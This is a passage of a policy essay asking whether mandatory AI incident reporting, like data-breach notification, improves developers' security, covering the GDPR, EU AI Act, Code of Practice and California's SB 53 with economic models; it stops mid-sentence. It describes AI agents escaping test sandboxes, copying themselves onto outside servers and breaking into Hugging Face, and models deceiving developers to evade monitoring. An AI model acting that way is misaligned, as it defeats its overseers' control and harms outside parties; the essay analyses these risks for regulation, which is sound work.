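# Does mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents improve developers' security? The comparison with data-breach notification

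## Why announcing breaches is expected to improve security

Breach notification laws require an organisation to tell a regulator, the affected people or both when personal data it holds are lost, exposed or stolen. The European Union and all fifty US states have such laws. They exist partly as a courtesy to the people affected and partly for an economic reason, which is that a firm that has to announce its security failures should be willing to spend more on preventing them. The EU AI Act and several US state laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to public authorities. Whether the economic argument also applies to AI incident reporting depends on how it works for personal data.

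### A cost that falls on other people

Suppose thieves copy an online shop's customer database. Criminals may take out loans in the customers' names, and the customers may spend months undoing the damage. The shop has to repair its systems but may suffer no other harm. The harm to the shop is its private cost, and the harm to others is the external cost. A firm that weighs only its private cost will turn down security measures that would save society far more than they cost.

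The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that companies are responsible for protecting the data but "bear none of the costs if your data is compromised". "None" is too strong, since even a careless firm has to clean up after an intrusion, but the argument holds as long as the firm's costs are much smaller than those of the people whose data is compromised.

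Suppose a breach would cost the shop €1 million and its customers €9 million, and a better security system, at €200,000 a year, would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. The system would save the shop and its customers a combined €500,000 a year on average (5% of €10 million), which is more than its price. But only €50,000 of that saving would go to the shop, so the shop doesn't buy the system.

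Customers can't see a firm's security from outside, and before notification laws they often never heard about breaches either, so it was hard for them to close the gap by leaving careless firms for careful ones. Schneier says companies at the time generally bet that customers wouldn't notice or, if they did, wouldn't know which company was to blame. In *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation*, the law-and-economics scholars Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018) also conclude that firms left to themselves would probably have too little reason to disclose breaches.

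A duty to notify adds a notice cost to each breach, meaning everything the firm loses by reporting it, through lost customers, lower share value, lawsuits, fines and staff time. If announcing the breach would cost the shop €4 million, its own loss from each breach rises from €1 million to €5 million. The security system then saves it €250,000 a year, so it buys the system. The duty is a nudge in the sense that it gives the firm an incentive but leaves the choice of security measures to the firm. (Behavioural economists use the word more narrowly, for prompts that involve no large financial stakes.) The shop might encrypt the database, hire a security team or delete records it doesn't need, and no official has to know which of these is best.

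The weak point in this argument is that the notice cost need not match the €9 million that the customers lose. It depends on how customers, investors, courts and journalists react, and in the example a notice cost below €3 million would not change the shop's decision. An earlier thesis by Nieuwesteeg, *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, shows how much estimates of this cost can vary. When the European Commission assessed its proposals for such laws, it counted only the expense of making the notification, which it put at between €125 and €20,000. Estimates of the damage to a firm's reputation ran as high as 2% of turnover, which would be €4 million for a shop with sales of €200 million a year.

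One security expert whom Nieuwesteeg interviewed for the thesis was sceptical, arguing that the law rewards firms for notifying rather than for improving security, and that a firm may find it cheaper to announce an occasional breach than to fix its systems. Nieuwesteeg found no support for this view in the literature or the other interviews, but the reasoning is still sound wherever announcements cost firms little.

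### From California to the GDPR

California's breach law, the first in the United States, took effect in July 2003. It required businesses and state agencies to tell California residents when an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal information. The original law gave regulators no role in this notification.

Schneier dates the first major breach under the law to February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint sold personal data on 145,000 people to criminals. The story was big news, ChoicePoint's share price fell sharply, and, according to Schneier, the embarrassment drove the company to improve its security. Other states passed their own laws over the following years, ending with Alabama in March 2018.

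Europe adopted the idea later and in stages. The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained no duty to report breaches. A 2009 directive imposed one on telecommunications providers, which have to report within 24 hours where feasible. Some member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, passed their own laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, extended the duty to public and private organisations in general. It defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. Because the definition depends on the result, a mislaid laptop can count as a breach, just as a hacker's intrusion does.

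The GDPR has two separate duties, with different audiences and different thresholds.

| | Telling the regulator (Article 33) | Telling the affected people (Article 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | Every breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms | Only a breach that is likely to result in a high risk to those rights and freedoms |
| Time limit | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach | Without undue delay, with no fixed number of hours |
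| Exceptions | A later report is possible if the organisation gives reasons for the delay | Encryption makes the data unusable; later measures have removed the high risk; or individual notice would take disproportionate effort, in which case a public announcement replaces it |

An organisation that fails to notify faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation doesn't define the threshold between risk and high risk. If a firm decides it needn't tell its customers about a breach and the regulator disagrees, the regulator can order it to tell them. Otherwise, the regulator may be the only one outside the firm to learn of a breach that poses a risk but not a high risk.

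Better security was not the main official purpose of breach-notification laws. Nieuwesteeg and Faure distinguish three social benefits of notification: people's right to know what has happened to their data, the spread of information about breaches, and the chance for victims to claim damages. EU lawmakers put the right to know first, while American lawmakers gave the benefits more equal weight. Writing just as the GDPR began to apply, Nieuwesteeg and Faure also concede that the European duty was "largely based on assumptions" about how organisations would respond. It was reasonable to expect the duty to give organisations an incentive to improve security, but nobody in Europe had yet tested this at the GDPR's scale.

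### The proposal to relax Article 33

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the duty to tell the regulator about breaches, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* reports that the deadline would grow from 72 to 96 hours and the threshold would rise towards higher-risk incidents. A firm would have to tell the regulator only about breaches likely to result in a high risk, the test that Article 34 already applies to telling the people affected.

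Neither change is law in December 2026. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. That position includes the 96-hour deadline and also revises which breaches firms must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, gives the reasoning for the threshold. Under that text, firms would not have to notify the regulator of breaches unlikely to create a high risk, but would still have to document them. It also calls for a common template for notifications and a common list of circumstances in which a breach does not count as high-risk.

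For now, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply, because the European Parliament has no agreed position on the Digital Omnibus. Talks with the Council can't start until it has one, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report in June (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), but the camps were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split inside its largest group, the European People's Party. The federation is lobbying for the simplifications, so it isn't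 neutral, but it has no obvious reason to invent a delay that it dislikes.

The extra day would probably change little. Hickman, of the law firm White & Case (2026), welcomes it but expects it to make hardly any difference to most companies, because a first report is a rough outline and the details follow. The higher threshold matters more. To see why, it helps to separate the possible effects of a notice.

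### Four routes from a notice to better security

A breach notice could improve security by affecting the firm's reputation, exposing it to lawsuits and fines, prompting regulators to follow up, or giving other firms lessons to draw on. These effects depend on different people reading the notice, and a law can enable some effects but not others.

People usually expect breach announcements to improve security through reputation, because firms will spend money on security to avoid bad publicity. Schneier argues that this public shaming depends on press coverage, and that the press lost interest as announcements grew in number and size. ChoicePoint's announcement was followed by one from LexisNexis, covering 300,000 people's data, and then one from Citigroup, covering 3.9 million. In Schneier's view, firms were left with only the cost of a mailing to customers, and they often turned that mailing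 into a marketing opportunity.

Reporting an incident to a regulator does not by itself create reputational pressure to improve security. If the regulator keeps the report confidential, customers and investors cannot react to it. The public learns of the incident only if the law also requires an announcement, the regulator publishes the report, or someone leaks it. AI incident laws require reports to public authorities, so the first thing to check about any such law is whether the public will also be told.

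Lawsuits also depend on disclosure, because people who don't know that a firm lost their data can't sue it. Nieuwesteeg and Faure describe American administrative penalties for failing to notify as usually about a hundredth of the European maximum; Virginia's, among the highest, is capped at $150,000. Class actions by customers can cost an American firm much more than that. A fine for failing to notify gives a firm a reason to report a breach, but only a fine for poor security, which the GDPR also allows, gives it a direct reason to prevent one. A notification can give the regulator evidence of poor security.

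Regulators' follow-up can improve security without any publicity. An official reads the report, asks how the intruder got in, and may insist on changes or return later to see whether the firm made them. The Digital Omnibus would weaken this process by raising the Article 33 threshold, which would remove mainly those reports that go to the regulator and not to the public. Firms would face much the same reputational pressure as now, but regulators would no longer be told about smaller failures that might have warned them of larger ones. They could still request the firm's own records of those breaches if they knew to ask. The reports' value also depends on the regulator. The Dutch security managers whom Nieuwesteeg interviewed saw little reason to cooperate with the government after a breach, because they didn't regard it as a centre of expertise.

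Breach reports can also improve security by teaching other firms, rather than by making them fear losses. If one company reports that attackers exploited a flaw in a common piece of software, many others can fix it. The reporting firm gains the least from this, so the prospect of teaching its competitors gives it no reason to spend more on its own security. Someone also has to collect the reports and share their contents. The managers in Nieuwesteeg's thesis said they already exchanged such information with competitors, which suggests that a law adds less here than one might expect.

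The routes can also interfere with each other. Firms tell a regulator more when they trust it to keep the details private, but Nieuwesteeg's thesis warns that a promise of confidentiality is of little use if another law makes the firm publish the same facts. A worse problem is that the losses from publicity that should persuade a firm to prevent breaches also give it a reason to hide them. Nieuwesteeg found that reputational damage is a major reason firms don't comply, and that sanctions improve compliance when regulators enforce them.

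The shop in the example shows how hard it is to remove the temptation to stay silent. Reporting costs it €4 million for certain. If it stays silent and the truth comes out, it loses the same €4 million and may also have to pay the €10 million fine. Even if the regulator always imposed the maximum fine, silence would cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below about 29%. A firm that never looks for intruders also has nothing to report or hide, a problem that the formal economic models cover directly.

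### Three kinds of harm from AI

All of this reasoning developed around leaks of personal data, where the victims are usually the firm's own customers and the firm has a list of their names. AI developers can also leak personal data, but AI lawmakers worry most about other kinds of incidents.

Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm. For example, an extortionist might have a coding model write a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays.

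Loss of control means that a model takes significant actions that its developer or operator did not tell it to take and had tried to prevent. Suppose engineers confine an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) to a single test machine. The agent finds a forgotten password there, uses it to get out, and starts running copies of itself on servers outside the company.

Of serious AI incidents, theft of model weights is the most like an ordinary data breach, because someone copies a file. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. An employee might copy them to a drive and sell them to a competitor, who can then run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

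The developer bears a different share of the harm in each case. The hospital's patients may never have bought anything from the developer of the coding model, in which case they can't take their business elsewhere, and they may never learn which model the extortionist used. The escaped agent may harm the owners of the outside servers, who had no dealings with the developer either. The stolen weights are the developer's most valuable property, so it has good reason to guard them whether or not a law requires it to report the theft. But the harm that a buyer later does with them falls on other people.

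## What AI developers must report, and to whom

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires a developer to tell the public about an incident. Developers report to an authority, which must keep most of what it learns confidential. The laws therefore create little of the reputational pressure that people expect from breach notification. Any improvement in security will probably come from fines, officials who follow up on reports, or lessons that authorities pass on to other developers. All of these depend on which incidents developers must report, and the EU and the American states differ widely on that.

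### The four harms in the AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident counts as serious if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists them:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
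- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which businesses have criticised. It isn't clear how costly property damage must be to count as serious harm, or whether a power cut that engineers fix within a week counts as irreversible.

The word "indirectly" makes some misuse reportable. If an extortionist locks a hospital's files with a program that a coding model wrote, and a patient dies as a result, the death could count as a serious incident even though the model didn't cause it directly.

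Theft of model weights is harder to fit into the definition. A thief who has only copied the weights hasn't yet hurt anybody, and the theft is difficult to describe as serious harm to property because the developer still has its own copy. An agent that escapes from its test machine and does no damage also falls outside the four harms. Both events may be near misses, which could have caused reportable harm but did not, and the definition doesn't cover near misses.

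### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act uses this definition in two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and AI in some medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

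The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The GDPR sets no such deadline for data protection regulators, so on paper Article 73 provides for firmer follow-up than breach notification does.

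The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission missed that date and released a draft for consultation on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) aims first to help authorities spot harmful patterns early, and second to make providers accountable for their systems. The draft covers only high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind most of the incidents that worry AI lawmakers.

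Article 73 may have little to apply to for now. Amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, separately from the data-protection proposals that are still before the European Parliament. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the principal requirements for high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 may still hold on paper. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed, and until they apply it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind.

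### The most capable models

The most important duty at present is in Article 55, which the postponement did not affect. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later.

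Article 55 gives no number of days. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, the time for a first report depends on the harm:

| Kind of incident | Days after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
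| Serious cybersecurity breach, including copied model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 |

A developer must report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was responsible. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

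These requirements give officials far more information than a short notice would. But the Code's five-day category for copied weights doesn't match the Act's list of harms. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own terms, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention weights. A developer whose weights had been stolen could therefore argue that it had nothing to report until someone used them to cause harm. A company that had signed the Code would find that harder to argue, because the Code lists copied weights as an incident to report.

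The rules are less clear when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline obviously applies then. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* finds the Act unclear about how severe an incident has to be. The Code mentions near misses only as data that a developer might attach to its report on a serious incident, so a developer with many near misses but no serious incident has no occasion to send them.

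The deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models less closely may never have to report. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents to the developer or the authorities. These rules reduce the advantage of monitoring less, but outsiders can't easily see what a model does inside the company that built it.

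The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Article 55 still binds developers that have not signed, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying and can expect more requests for information.

### Confidentiality and fines in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to information that authorities obtain under it. These rules protect trade secrets, among other things. They don't stop officials from sharing a report with each other, and the Commission can share information with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the Code, developers should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they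 don't need to publish incident reports.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the GDPR, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code gives developers no immunity, so an honest report with a good root-cause analysis could show that a developer had neglected its other duties under the Act, and the AI Office could fine the developer for that.

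Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to refusing to hand over information, as The Next Web also reports. Christoph gives a lower limit for that offence, 1% or €7.5 million, but this appears to be a mistake.

The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model directly and ask for changes. Lawyers describe the last power differently. According to MLex (2026), Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the office can't restrict a model's availability in Europe and that fines are its strongest power. Christoph writes that the office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These views differ less than they seem to, because a provider that refuses such a demand faces a fine.

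The office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They had assumed only about five to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. A modest team could get to know that many companies well if it had the technical skill to judge their reports.

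### Unreleased models and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At least one of the models had not been released. Lawyers have since disagreed about whether the AI Act applies to a case like this, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

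The reading that favours developers follows the Act's wording closely. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) excludes internal tests of unreleased models from the Act entirely, and that Article 55 in any case applies only to providers of models already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also supports this reading because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Scannell, who takes the same side, told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

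An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

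The Act gives the Commission's position some support. Its exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system's intended purpose, so it is a weak basis for requiring reports of an agent's accidental escape onto the internet. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is a stronger basis because it covers serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as by its use. The Code also treats risk management as a duty that begins during development. Recitals can guide a court, but neither they nor a voluntary code can create a duty that the Act's articles exclude.

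On the wording alone, the developers' reading seems stronger to me than the Commission's, but the purpose of the Act favours the Commission.

Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation and says the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

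Even the Commission's reading would leave out many incidents. If an agent breaks out of its test machine but engineers catch it before it leaves the company's network, there is no effect on the EU market. The theft of unreleased weights would presumably have no such effect either until someone used them, even though a developer's newest weights may be the ones most worth stealing.

The AI Office can ask questions without waiting for an incident report. MLex wrote in September that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says the topics include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Such requests can reveal weak security before it causes an incident, but officials have to know what to ask.

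### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding ones, to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It has four categories, which METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also sets out:

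- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

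This threshold is much higher than the EU's. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, California requires no report. If the extortionist's program leads to the death of one hospital patient, the AI Act's definition probably covers the incident, but SB 53's does not, because it counts misuse only when the harm is catastrophic. If an escaped agent wrecks a stranger's servers without injuring anyone, the developer must report it only if the incident meets every condition of the fourth category.

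That fourth category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena find it hard to apply. It isn't clear when a model that works around a restriction is deceiving anyone, and a single incident with limited damage may be little evidence of the risk of a catastrophe. They doubt that the Hugging Face breach met every condition. They also object that the developer has to settle these questions before it owes a report, even though the report is supposed to help the authorities settle them. They propose making theft of a model and loss of control reportable even without harm.

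SB 53 covers unreleased models, where the AI Act is weakest. Its reporting section, published by CounselStack, requires the state's reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default schedule is every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Arnold and Llerena warn that duties tied to risk assessments can backfire, because a developer can reduce what it has to disclose by assessing less if the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

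California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Unlike the Code of Practice, SB 53 doesn't require a root-cause analysis.

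New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Its penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Other developers may learn something from it, but customers and investors won't be able to tell which company had an incident, unless there are so few incidents that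 they can guess.

SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Several frontier AI bills are before Congress, but none has become law. Federal guidance from October 2026 defines "control incidents" and near misses, which the state laws largely leave out, but the guidance is voluntary.

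### How the duties compare with breach notification

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people | A serious incident involving one of four harms | A critical safety incident, which in three of four categories requires actual harm |
| Recipient | The data protection regulator, and the affected people if the risk is high | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
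| Publicity | Affected people hear of high-risk breaches | No public notice; Article 78 confidentiality applies | No public notice; anonymised annual summary from January 2027 |
| Deadline | 72 hours where feasible for the regulator | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

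The fines give developers a much stronger financial reason to report in the EU than in California. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion expects a report to cost it €50 million, because it doubts that the authorities can keep the report secret. If it stays silent and the incident is discovered, it loses the same €50 million and also pays the maximum fine. In the EU that fine could reach €600 million, so silence would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery was below about 8%. In California, silence would be cheaper at any chance below about 98%.

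Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging to developers, so they are less tempted to stay silent, but it also weakens their incentive to prevent incidents. Arnold and Llerena add that where disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most attract more scrutiny than those that disclose little. Mandatory reporting can reduce that disadvantage, but only for incidents that the law clearly covers.

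Breach-notification rules still apply when an AI agent exposes personal data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that whether a breach is reportable does not depend on there being a human attacker. But the GDPR puts the duty to notify on the organisation responsible for the data. If another firm's escaped agent copies a company's customer records, the company itself has to tell its regulator and perhaps its customers, and it bears the consequences of that announcement.

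## What economic models predict

A small economic model gives a rough idea of how much confidentiality weakens a developer's incentive to prevent incidents, and helps work out what happens when a developer hides an incident or never notices it.

### How much security a firm buys

Suppose a firm spends s million euros a year on security. If it spends nothing, it has a 20% chance of a serious incident in any year. Spending lowers that chance along the curve p(s) = 0.2·e^(−s), on which each extra €0.69 million halves the chance. An incident costs the firm C million euros, which covers its own losses and the notice cost but not the harm to anyone else. The firm picks s to minimise its total expected cost:

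s + p(s)·C

A developer keeps spending on security until one more euro reduces its expected losses by one euro. If an incident would cost it C and it spends s on security, both in millions of euros, that point comes when 0.2·C·e^(−s) = 1. The best choice is therefore s = ln(0.2·C), which leaves the chance of an incident at p = 1/C. If C is below €5 million, even the first euro isn't worth spending, and the chance stays at 20%.

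The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real developer. An incident causes €100 million of harm, of which the firm bears €10 million.

| Case | Firm's cost per incident, C (€ million) | Security spending (€ million a year) | Yearly chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 10 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Public report with a notice cost of 10 | 20 | 1.39 | 5% |
| The same duty, but the firm detects and reports only half of its incidents | 15 | 1.10 | 6.7% |
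| Confidential report with a notice cost of 1 | 11 | 0.79 | 9.1% |
| Firm bears all the harm | 100 | 3.00 | 1% |

The public report halves the chance of an incident, though the notice cost would have to be €90 million to lower that chance to 1%. The confidential report reduces the chance by less than a fifth as much. It has no effect on a firm that loses only €1 million per incident because outsiders suffer almost all the harm. The report raises that firm's cost per incident to €2 million, still below the €5 million at which spending on security becomes worthwhile for the firm.

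These results depend on the shape of the curve relating security spending to the chance of an incident. If that chance were 0.2/(1 + s), so that returns to extra spending diminished sooner, doubling the firm's cost per incident from €10 million to €20 million would cut the chance only from 14% to 10%. The chance falls on either curve, but nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth for an AI developer.

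Imperfect detection weakens the incentive because the firm pays the notice cost only for incidents that it finds. Assuming that it finds half of them may be too pessimistic. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents, and that the company's offline monitoring doesn't cover all internal use. A firm that found three-quarters of its incidents would face an average cost of €17.5 million per incident and accept a 5.7% chance of having one. But the share of known incidents that a scan finds is weak evidence of how many remain unknown.

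Some recent models of the AI industry leave out the concealment of incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI providers lose standing with consumers when they have incidents, which occur at a base rate that starts at 20% per round. An incident loses half its weight in about two rounds. The simulation doesn't include whistleblowers or regulators who discover hidden failures in an audit, so it can't show what happens when a provider keeps an incident secret. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how regulation affects companies' investment in safety and performance, but not whether they disclose incidents. The older literature on law enforcement and data breaches is more useful for understanding concealment.

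### When silence is cheaper

A firm that knows about an incident can compare the notice cost with the expected cost of silence. Suppose the notice cost is €10 million and an authority audits 10% of firms each year. If a fine is the only consequence of being caught, it must exceed €100 million for the firm to report, since a 10% chance of losing €100 million costs €10 million on average. If discovery also makes the incident public, the caught firm pays the notice cost as well, so the fine only has to exceed €90 million. If the authority audits only 5% of firms, the required fine roughly doubles.

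In the version with publicity, a 10% audit rate gives a developer reason to report if notice costs it no more than one-ninth of the fine. California's maximum fine could therefore encourage reporting only when notice costs up to about $110,000. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum could do so up to about €67 million. Both figures assume that the authority always imposes the maximum fine and that its audits never miss anything.

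A firm that would conceal an incident still has some incentive to prevent one. If the fine is €50 million, the firm hides the incident because silence costs it an average of €6 million (10% of €60 million), while reporting costs €10 million. It still faces an average cost of €16 million per incident, so it accepts a 6.25% chance of an incident rather than the 10% it would accept without any law. But the authority learns of the incident only if it happens to audit that firm. Otherwise, it can't follow up or warn others.

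The effect of publicity is also limited. With that €50 million fine, a firm stops reporting once the notice cost passes about €5.6 million. Each further €1 million of bad publicity then adds only €100,000 to the firm's expected cost, because the firm suffers the publicity only if an auditor finds the incident. A law that relies on bad publicity therefore needs enough enforcement to make concealing an incident more expensive than reporting it.

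*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who decide whether to commit a harmful act and an authority that examines some of them and fines the guilty. The authority offers a lower, certain penalty to anyone who confesses. If it sets this penalty equal to the average penalty for staying silent, or slightly below, every guilty person confesses and nobody has more or less reason to commit the act than before. If staying silent carries a 10% chance of a €100 million fine, the penalty for confessing should be €10 million. The same reasoning applies to a firm that takes precautions against accidental spills and reports any that happen.

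Self-reporting in this model saves money because the authority no longer has to examine people who have confessed. It also removes risk, which matters to people who would rather pay €10 million for certain than face a small chance of losing €100 million. But self-reporting alone does not deter anyone, so a legislator who adds a reporting duty and leaves fines and audits unchanged should expect cheaper enforcement, and better security only if the savings pay for more enforcement or the reports improve security in some other way.

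Breach-notification laws encourage prevention through the cost of giving notice, but no official sets that cost, and it may become too high for audits to keep firms reporting. If the law keeps reports confidential to lower the cost, an authority could make up for the weaker prevention with a penalty for the incident itself. In the worked example, a confidential report costing €1 million, combined with a €9 million penalty that is certain to be imposed, would give the same 5% chance of an incident as the public report. The fine for not reporting would then have to be large enough to outweigh both the reporting cost and the penalty.

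Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why real offenders often don't confess. The discount for confessing may be too small, or offenders may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty. Some know that their offence is unusually hard to detect. Others don't know that they have committed one, such as a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A higher fine may persuade someone who is hiding an offence to report it, but it can't make a firm report an offence it doesn't know about.

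### Why audits can't separate concealment from ignorance

Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, built a model around this difficulty. It is a principal–agent model, in which one party (here a regulator) tries to influence others whose actions it can't fully see (here firms). The version that Laube and Böhme presented at a workshop in 2015 has two identical firms that stand for a whole economy. It proceeds in these steps:

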